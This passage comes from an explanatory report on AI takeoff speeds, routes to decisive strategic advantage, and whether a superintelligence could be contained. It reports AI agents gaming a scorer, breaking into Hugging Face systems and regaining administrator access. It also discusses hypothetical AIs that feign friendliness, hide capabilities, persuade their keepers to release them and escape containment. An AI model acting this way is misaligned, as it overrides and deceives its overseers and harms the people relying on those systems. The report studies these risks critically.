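The agents also did not achieve a lasting escape. They sent commands to outside computers, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what was happening. On 19 July, however, agents using a different research model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. Other agents took control of part of the surrounding research infrastructure the same day. Ending a run does not undo what the agent has already done, and it helps only if people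 know which run to end.

The incident was fast, but it was not a hard takeoff, because the agents gained access to more computers without becoming much more intelligent. They were looking for a general method of fooling the scorer and had not found it by 13 July. They often cooperated clumsily. They built confident theories from very little evidence, impersonated one another by accident, and in one case allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

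A METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, provided better evidence on speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that share too.

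This is stronger evidence of feedback than earlier productivity surveys gave, but a twofold acceleration would fit ten years of progress into five years, not months. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted their research and did not yet carry it out independently, though there were signs that this would soon change. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that judgement because it had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the study. Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

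## How greater intelligence could become decisive power

The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost their access within about two days. To take over, a machine with a decisive strategic advantage would have to hold its gains permanently while governments, armies and rival companies tried to reverse them.

### Bostrom's skills and stages

*Superintelligence 8*, another post for the reading group on Bostrom's book, lists the six skills he thought would matter most to a machine seeking control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He called them superpowers, and a machine has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. It wouldn't need all six at first, because a machine with a great talent for AI research could give itself the others.

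This definition assumes much of what the argument has to prove. A machine that can out-hack every company, criminal gang and intelligence agency combined has already won in that field. The list describes what a machine would need but doesn't answer the difficult question of how it would get so far ahead.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. The last column adds the assumptions that each one needs.

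| Stage | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critical point | Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself | One project gets there clearly before the others |
| Recursive self-improvement | The AI does most of the work of improving itself and acquires the superpowers it lacks | Returns stay high, and skill at AI research leads to skill at strategy, persuasion and the rest |
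| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to | It has a lasting aim, and nobody sees through the pretence in time |
| Open action | The AI carries out its plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition | It has the physical means to win and to keep itself running afterwards |

The covert stage may require less skill than it appears to. Although the agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated on OpenAI's own systems, the company took a week after the attack to identify them. The open stage has the least evidence, because no AI system has yet had to power or defend itself.

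### Gorillas, elephants and conquistadors

People who expect intelligence to bring power usually point to what humans have done to other animals. Bostrom sometimes compares humans with gorillas, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Both are primates, but humans dominate the planet while gorillas are close to extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use orangutans in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that most people wish orangutans no harm but destroy their forests for the land.

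*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that brains had grown far more before humans appeared, without any such gain in power. An elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than a mouse's, yet elephants do not rule over mice. Davis asked why a supercomputer should not be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

The timing is also a problem, because people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but no cities, writing or metal tools. One reader of the post argued that their abilities were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another replied that Stone Age people had still spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Intelligence seems to have brought some power early on, but most of it came later, from knowledge that people stored, shared and built into tools.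 A machine could learn the stored knowledge much faster than our ancestors produced it, but learning it would not give the machine ownership of the tools.

The Spanish conquest of the Americas is a closer comparison, because it had people on both sides. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) debated how Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Sceptics pointed to the diseases the Spaniards carried and their many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that a machine would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them taking its advice.

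That is plausible, but the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Their success is evidence that a small force with better weapons and willing allies can bring down a large state. It does not show how much of this could be achieved by intelligence alone.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a fictional AI called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic. In The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a critical review, the plot comes down to an AI that kills off humanity with an engineered disease. The technical assumptions are more interesting than the plot. A list from the makers of a video version, AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets them out with quotations from the book:

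- Sable has a long-term memory and keeps learning.
- It reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read.
- It performs better the more machines it runs on, so that 200,000 chips work like brains that share their memories.
- It hides what it can do. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back because a proof would attract attention.

In its first sixteen hours, Sable produces over a trillion units of thought. By the book's calculation, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all, if each is worth one word. This comparison to a single thinker assumes that Sable's chips share memory. By the author's arithmetic, each chip on its own thinks about thirty times as fast as a person, so it does about a month of human thinking in a sixteen-hour day. Without shared memory, Sable is like 200,000 workers with a month each. That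 is a formidable workforce, but some kinds of thought take longer than a month, however many people are thinking.

The video replaces the single mind with many separate copies that reason in words, as today's systems do. Its makers think more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, because it could think faster, never rest and copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human adult takes twenty years to produce.

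Karnofsky makes a similar case in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. This argument relies on the number of AIs and doesn't require superintelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate twenty million AI researchers at one company, which would equal about a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's population. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that falling costs and new chips could multiply the number of running AIs about 25-fold a year. At that rate, twenty million would become eight billion, roughly the world's population, in under two years.

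All of those AIs would run on chips that people own and supply with electricity. Unlike Karnofsky's other planet, the data centres that hold those chips are within people's reach.

### What a four-month lead is worth

A small lead over rivals can become a large one if research suddenly speeds up. In an example devised for this report, suppose the leading company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and crossing a capability threshold makes its research ten times as fast. In the four months before the rival reaches the same threshold, the leader makes 40 months of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up tenfold too, so the gap stays at 40 months of progress at the old pace.

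Leaders rarely keep their advantages to themselves, however. The table shows how the gap changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Nothing reaches the rival | 40 |
| After one month, the rival steals the system that crossed the threshold | 10 |
| Shared suppliers and copied methods make the rival five times as fast as soon as the leader crosses | 8 |
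| Nothing reaches the rival, but both companies' pace climbs steadily to tenfold over four years | 5.5 after four months, about 38 after four years |

In the case of theft, the leader has had only one month alone at the higher speed. With shared suppliers, which might sell both companies the same improved chips or AI tools, the rival covers its last four months of work in 0.8 months, while the leader makes eight months of progress.

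Unlike the other two, a gradual acceleration doesn't shrink the final gap much, because the rival follows the same path four months behind and the leader is always moving faster. But it delays the gap by years, which gives the rival time to copy and steal, and governments time to intervene.

If AI progress accelerated tenfold, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the earlier pace, which is roughly the gap between the best AI systems of early 2023 and those of mid-2026. A company that had the later systems while everyone else had the earlier ones would make a great deal of money and be far better at finding flaws in software, but it could not defeat an army. For a four-month lead to be decisive, progress would have to accelerate much more than tenfold, or those 40 months of progress would have to include something like the step to superintelligence.

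### Hanson's economy

The economist Robin Hanson thinks no single project would keep such a lead, because growth comes from a whole economy. He debated this with Yudkowsky in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011, and MIRI later published both exchanges as a book. The word "foom" in the book's title refers to a sudden explosion of this kind.

In the debate collected by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Hanson compared AI with farming and industry. Each changed the world and made its early adopters rich, but no single farm or factory took over the rest. In his view, useful knowledge consists of many small improvements made by different people, and a firm that trades for them does better than one that tries to make everything itself. He expected an AI project, likewise, to buy most of what it needed and sell most of what it made, so others would advance along with it.

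Hanson also expected rapid change. He thought people would learn to copy human brains as software, and as Häggström (2013) describes it, cheap copies of minds would then quickly transform the labour market and the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that a single AI would improve itself enough, within weeks or even hours, to be able to take over the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* remarks that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's position look less relevant now than in 2008. His forecast about brains does look less plausible now, but the argument about trade doesn't depend on it.

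Christiano used numbers to make a similar argument in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*. Another reader had disputed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. A 10,000-fold gain turns a billion dollars into ten trillion, about an eighth of what the world produced in 2014. The leading AI companies have much larger budgets today. One that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach ten trillion.

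The other reader thought half the economy was the wrong threshold, because a project might need to outmatch only the armed forces, or it might steal wealth faster than the economy created it. Christiano replied that if one firm came to dominate the economy, states with armies would be more likely to confiscate its property than to let it rob them.

He allowed one exception, in which the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world and a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. He considered this unlikely, particularly if people saw it coming, because others would then buy into the field early. Hanson's case is weakest at the same point, because trade spreads growth as long as a firm needs what others sell, and a firm whose AI could replace most of its suppliers would need much less.

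### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but argued that there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, steamships with iron hulls had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough in future.

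A project could build up such a lead by keeping its own ideas secret while using everyone else's published ones, so it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Spies and leaks would reduce the lead, but Kokotajlo saw no reason for them to become ten times as effective just because technology moved ten times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. He thought one AI project would leak far less than a whole economy like Britain's, which failed to keep its industrial techniques from spreading abroad.

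Kokotajlo also wrote that a six-month lead at these speeds would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years he thought necessary.

He found the larger error himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He pictured two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If a strong wind then pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration, the distance hardly grows and the time between them shrinks.

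The wind stands for public research. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, a three-year lead. If the world starts producing 1,000 a year, the same 300 secrets give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping the three-year lead would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He also concluded that the more widely a takeoff is shared, the less likely anyone is to gain a decisive advantage from it.

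The correction brings his view close to Hanson's, but it depends on how much of the progress is public. In the four-month example, the leader's acceleration is entirely private, so its lead does not shrink. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still have enough for a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for instance by lobbying.

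### One skill may be enough

A machine might also gain a decisive advantage without being ahead in everything. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, suggested that writers had concentrated on hard takeoffs because, if a machine is vastly better at everything, they don't have to ask which abilities it would need. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small lead in one destructive technology might be enough, provided the machine was also moderately good at production and logistics.

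Sotala supports the claim about attack by quoting the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks attackers generally benefit from new technology before defenders do. Defenders also have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. But Schneier adds that society usually wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. He leaves open whether that will remain true as technology advances.

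Sotala's main condition is that the attacker must be able to rebuild. A machine that wiped out the people who run its power stations would soon have no power. The method also depends on the machine's goals. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could accept almost any amount of destruction, but one whose goal is for living people to be happy would need a much gentler method, which might take more intelligence. Sotala also warns that a machine under threat might attack before it could rebuild, if it judged that waiting was riskier.

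His argument therefore requires a less intelligent machine than Bostrom's does, but more industrial infrastructure. In a comment on the post, the researcher Vadim Kosoy pointed out that the infrastructure requirement gets easier to meet over time, because people keep automating systems that a machine would otherwise need them to run.

### Tools, factories and slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They describe three steps, which Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates with an example from law. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a good tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion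 is slow, and where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

They also think human power has always come mainly from technology, since modern people can change the climate with the same brains their ancestors had. Better AI will also make the people who use it more powerful, so a rogue system would face banks, armies and security teams with AI of their own.

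The argument about diffusion is persuasive for a product that somebody has to buy, test and trust. An AI policy researcher quoted in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* makes the same point about government, saying that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into structures that evolved over decades. But AI agents can break into an organization's systems without the organization adopting them, as happened when agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

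Slow diffusion also weakens the claim about defenders. If hospitals and power companies take decades to adopt AI, they will go without its protection during that time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that critical infrastructure often runs software with known flaws left unfixed for years. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply, argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, they need not keep resembling those of earlier technologies. It also warns against slowing down defence while adversaries speed up attack.

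A balance of power also requires the other AIs to side with people. In a comment under his retraction, Kokotajlo described a coup in which powerful systems decide the moment has come and join together against the people in charge. Such a coup would require systems with different makers and tasks to reach a bargain and trust one another to keep it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated readily, but they belonged to one company and were trying to pass the same kind of test.

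Physical work is a harder obstacle. Understanding AI, a newsletter, observed that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. One reader expected this to change soon and suggested banning such robots so that computers would keep needing people. Yudkowsky and Soares's website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, argues that companies may put AIs in charge of robots without being tricked into it, and that the longer AI takes to become dangerous, the more robots there will be.

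A machine could also pay people. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a language model with an account on the social network X that asked its followers for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that people will give money to a program that asks for it, but hiring a workforce to help overthrow its own government would be much harder.

Kokotajlo accepts that a superintelligence could not do much in the physical world at first. In a podcast interview with Rodriguez, he predicted that it would then put its resources into robotics, convert existing car factories and create a robot economy within months. He may be underestimating how much of the delay would come from things other than thinking. If a new machine takes two years to design and three years to build and test, a superintelligence that designed it instantly would still need the other three years.

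However, the years it takes to build factories protect people only if they use that time to respond, and people are slow to respond too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if technology moved ten times as fast and people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

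### Sabotage between states

Rival governments might stop any country from building a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would regard another country's race to superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because that country could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to the rest. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference, then through open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. Because every government can expect this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

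Data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still get in. If that is right, a leader could be four months ahead and still unable to use its lead.

Deterrence works only if rivals notice in time and are willing to act. In the four-month example, a government that needed three months to detect the acceleration and agree on a response would face a project that had already made 30 months of progress. Deterrence matters most against a sudden acceleration, which would be harder to deter than a gradual one. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on inspections and make clear what would provoke an attack.

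Historical examples raise doubts about whether a leading power would be willing to use its advantage. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries developed nuclear weapons. The United States also did not use its four years as the only nuclear power to take over the world. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* disagreed about whether it could have, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing an enormous territory to Germany.

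Sabotage would also come too late against an AI that had already spread to a great many machines. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, discusses a RAND paper on how to fight such an AI. The options include detonating nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics over a wide area, destroying the internet, and using other AI systems against it. All of them would do immense damage and might fail, and Clark concludes that humanity should at present expect to lose. This conclusion does not apply to an AI that still runs only on its developer's computers.

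### Who would hold the power

A government or a company could gain a decisive advantage with an AI that did exactly what it was told. Lawfare reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, claimed in 2024 that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In his scenario, that country is the United States or China, and it uses the AI as a tool.

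*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by people separately from takeover by AI because the remedies differ. Making AI reliably obedient would do much to prevent an AI takeover, but it could help a person seize power. Fisher points out in *Liberty by Design* that a commander with fully automated forces would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on civilians. Sharing control of the AI systems among many people would help prevent a human takeover, but it would do little to stop an AI that none of them could control.

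Hendrycks and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which people gradually hand control to AI. Companies let AI make more of their decisions because their competitors do, and armies do the same because a force without AI would lose. Each step saves time or money. Eventually people lose the skills to run things themselves, and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods. This route doesn't require a seizure of power, a secret plan, a lead over rivals or a hard takeoff.

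People can depend on systems in this way without being dominated by them, as they already do with power grids they could not live without. The dependence would become domination if the systems did things that people objected to but could not stop without doing themselves unacceptable harm.

The categories can also overlap. When Kokotajlo imagined a company gaining control of a government, he usually assumed that the AIs it had built or bought had already taken over the company. The government, and perhaps most of the company's staff, would think ambitious executives were behind the lobbying.

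## Why a superintelligence would be hard to contain

An AI that turned against its owners would have to affect something beyond the computers it ran on. The obvious precaution is to contain it by restricting its access to the outside world. A computer with no network connection, no robots to control and a guard beside the off switch seems safe enough to hold even a superintelligence.

A completely sealed computer would be useless because nobody could read its answers, and nobody would spend billions of dollars on one. Once people read an answer and act on it, the machine has affected the world through them. Its owners can reduce this influence by asking fewer questions or accepting shorter answers, but that also makes the machine less useful.

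### From the sealed world to the Oracle

Chalmers called the most complete form of containment a "leakproof singularity". Developers would create AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out, study its behavior, and connect it to the real world only if it seemed benign. He concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless. The developers would have to look into the simulated world to learn anything, and what they saw could influence them. They would also keep a way to release the AI, because many of the benefits would depend on releasing it. An AI that knew about the developers could tell them, perhaps truthfully, how many lives it would save if released and how many people would die while they hesitated.

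Containment would require restricting the information that reaches an AI as well as the information it sends out, because an AI that understood human psychology could work out what would persuade its keepers. Today's language models already fail to meet this condition, since developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers noted that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. He imagined superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes at once and look only at the statistics after the simulations finish. This would leak much less, but the beings would learn only the statistics they had chosen in advance to collect.

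Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined a more practical design, an "Oracle AI" that does nothing except answer questions. They judged that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One reason, given by Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, is that most Oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers.

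Even an Oracle, a machine built only to answer questions, could have an incentive to influence events outside its box. Suppose a regulator asks an Oracle trained to make accurate predictions whether a bank will fail this month. If it predicts survival, the bank has a 95 per cent chance of surviving. If it predicts failure, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing. The Oracle scores better by predicting failure, so it ruins a sound bank without malice and without leaving its box. This happens only if the Oracle takes the effect of its own answer into account. Armstrong and O'Rorke were looking for designs that would remove the incentive.

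Shorter answers leave less room for manipulation. According to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has suggested limiting a contained AI to answering yes or no. This would make the AI much less useful. A ten-page report stored as plain computer text takes about 144,000 yes-or-no choices, so delivering it at one answer a minute would take 100 days. Even a single answer can matter a great deal, for example when it determines which of two drugs a company spends the next five years testing.

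### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky began using a role-play to test an objection that people new to the subject often raise, that the guard could simply refuse to open the box. One person played the contained AI and another the gatekeeper, and they exchanged typed messages. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real money or any other reward outside the game.

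Yudkowsky played the AI against two people who were confident they would not give in, and both let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two. He has never published the transcripts, so outsiders know only the results.

One win is enough to show that a gatekeeper who is determined to refuse can be persuaded, but the games are weak evidence for anything stronger. Even if the five games were a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The gatekeepers were volunteers interested in the subject, and they knew that no real machine would go free. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether those who lost gave in to an argument that would also work on a real guard or to one about the game itself, such as the claim that a surprising result would make people take the risks of AI more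 seriously.

Chalmers was much more confident, writing that a superintelligence will leave its virtual world if it wants to and is in communication with people. The games don't establish this, but they may understate the danger, since the AI player was human and had a few hours at most.

### Measured persuasion

Researchers can now test real AI systems instead of people pretending to be them. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists reasons why AI might be more persuasive than people: it can draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, never gets tired, and has no reputation to lose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

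In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of the debaters later had two days of coaching, when they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, and then returned for another round.

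| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI writing at human speed and length | about 10 points |
| AI without these limits | 13 to 14 points |

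The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with how much of what the partner wrote was inaccurate.

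The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

These are strong results from a large study whose main comparisons were registered in advance, but persuading its participants was very different from persuading a guard to release an AI. Participants had no duty to resist, and changing their minds cost them at most a pound, whereas a guard has been told what to refuse, expects manipulation and could lose a job or much more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

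Even if the effects of persuasion fade, that would not help much if the guard had to give in only once. A contained system might talk to its keepers every day for years, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. If each conversation had a one in a thousand chance of success, independently of the others, a thousand conversations would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the chance were one in a hundred thousand, the figure would be only 1 per cent. The experiments can't show which rate is closer to the truth for a trained guard, and they tested systems that fall far short of superintelligence.

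### A theorem about perfect checkers

To avoid relying on a guard's judgement, people could have a computer check whether a superintelligence's program would do harm before it acted. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a perfect checker is mathematically impossible. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, the problem of predicting whether a program will eventually stop or run forever.

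1. No procedure can solve the halting problem for every program and every input. Suppose one could. Somebody could then write a program that applies the procedure to itself and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. Either way the prediction is wrong.
2. Now suppose there is a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
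3. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world so that this part harms nobody, and then carries out an action known to be harmful. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops.
4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. If it reports harm, T stops. If it reports no harm, T runs forever.
5. The harm-checker has therefore solved the halting problem for T. Since T could be any program, this contradicts the first step, and no perfect harm-checker can exist.

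Such a checker would have to be able to settle Goldbach's conjecture, for example, which nobody has proved or disproved since 1742. The conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let T be a program that tries these numbers in order and stops if it finds an exception. The program "run T, then do harm" does harm only if T stops, which happens only if the conjecture is false.

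Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that its possible actions include a harmful one. An ordinary laptop meets the first condition, apart from its limited memory, and would meet the second if somebody connected it to something dangerous. The theorem therefore has little to do with intelligence. Chalmers had made a similar point in reply to another critic, noting that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computing systems despite their enormous differences in intelligence.

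Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety and come to no harm. They doubt that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice, but accept that computability theory can't settle the question.

### What the theorem leaves open

The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond what the proof establishes. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, pointed out that the proof is about a single procedure for all programs, whereas developers need to know about the one program they have built. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that a particular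 operating system meets its specification.

The history of "busy beavers", which Alfonseca and colleagues use to illustrate how hard such problems are, also supports this reply. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all very simple computers with a given number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper came out, the best five-state machine found so far stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether any of about 40 others would run longer before stopping. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer, which settled the five-state case even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

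Developers could also limit how long a program runs. If they always stop it after a million steps, the halting problem doesn't arise, and a checker could in principle work through everything the program might do with every possible input. But this could take far too long, because even 300 yes-or-no facts about the world have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A checker could instead block whatever it cannot prove safe. The theorem allows this because Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A checker that blocks everything never lets harm through, but it fails the second condition. The proof thus makes the original dilemma precise, since a checker that never lets a harmful program through must also block some harmless ones.

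The first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), claimed that containment itself was impossible. The 2021 version claims this only of "total containment", and adds that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small but positive number. But an error rate measured on ordinary programs is a poor guide to the error rate on programs that a superintelligence has chosen because they pass the check.

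Alfonseca and colleagues also doubt that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, could help. It works for restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers, but a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world. CSER replies that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs and could make its workings easier to check. CSER is right about the mathematics, but the pessimists have a strong case on the engineering. Nobody has defined "harm" precisely enough for a proof, and the large neural networks behind current AI are much harder to analyse than an operating system that people wrote line by line.

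### Containing weaker systems

In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca compared the problem to controlling a person, and asked whether anyone can be controlled in all circumstances. No one can, but prisons keep nearly all their inmates from escaping, partly because the inmates are no more intelligent than the guards and have far fewer resources. A contained AI of roughly human ability might be in a similar position, especially if it ran slowly enough for its keepers to follow.

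Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect an early period in which people could observe less advanced systems without giving them control of anything. The persuasion experiments give his optimism some support, because limiting the speed and length of the AI's messages removed its advantage over the best human persuaders.

The escapes of 2026 show that careless containment fails, since the agents got out through weaknesses that OpenAI's staff already had reason to investigate. They don't show that careful containment would fail, but they do give a reason to doubt that companies will be careful, especially as every website or tool they connect to an agent weakens containment.

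Containment that is bound to fail eventually can still be useful. Before it fails, developers could learn what a system does under different conditions, and stop if they found something alarming. But a company four months ahead of its rivals could study a contained system for at most four months before a competitor had one of its own, which the competitor might not contain. Yampolskiy has argued that nobody should let an AI out of its box under any circumstances. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because somebody will probably build an unconfined AI in the end, and it would presumably be better if the first one were benign.

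A hard takeoff would make containment even more difficult, because a system might become superintelligent within weeks, behind barriers that people had tested only on something far less capable. In a soft takeoff, developers could test each form of containment on systems slightly weaker than the next one and fix failures while they were still small.

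## Why a superintelligence would be hard to predict

A superintelligence would be easier to contain if its keepers knew what it was going to try, but Vinge thought nobody could know. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity because he saw it as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vernor Vinge encountered this problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to Vinge's account, which is quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment. In his 1993 essay, Vinge said that science-fiction writers had once placed unknowable futures millions of years away, but now expected them much sooner.

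Vinge thought some superhuman machines would be harder to predict than others. A "weakly superhuman" machine would be a human-like mind that runs very fast, and people can imagine what a human mind could do with a thousand years to think. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. To illustrate this, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

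A forecaster, though, may only need to know how things turn out, which can be much easier than supplying a character's actual plans and words, as a novelist must.

### Unknown moves and a known winner

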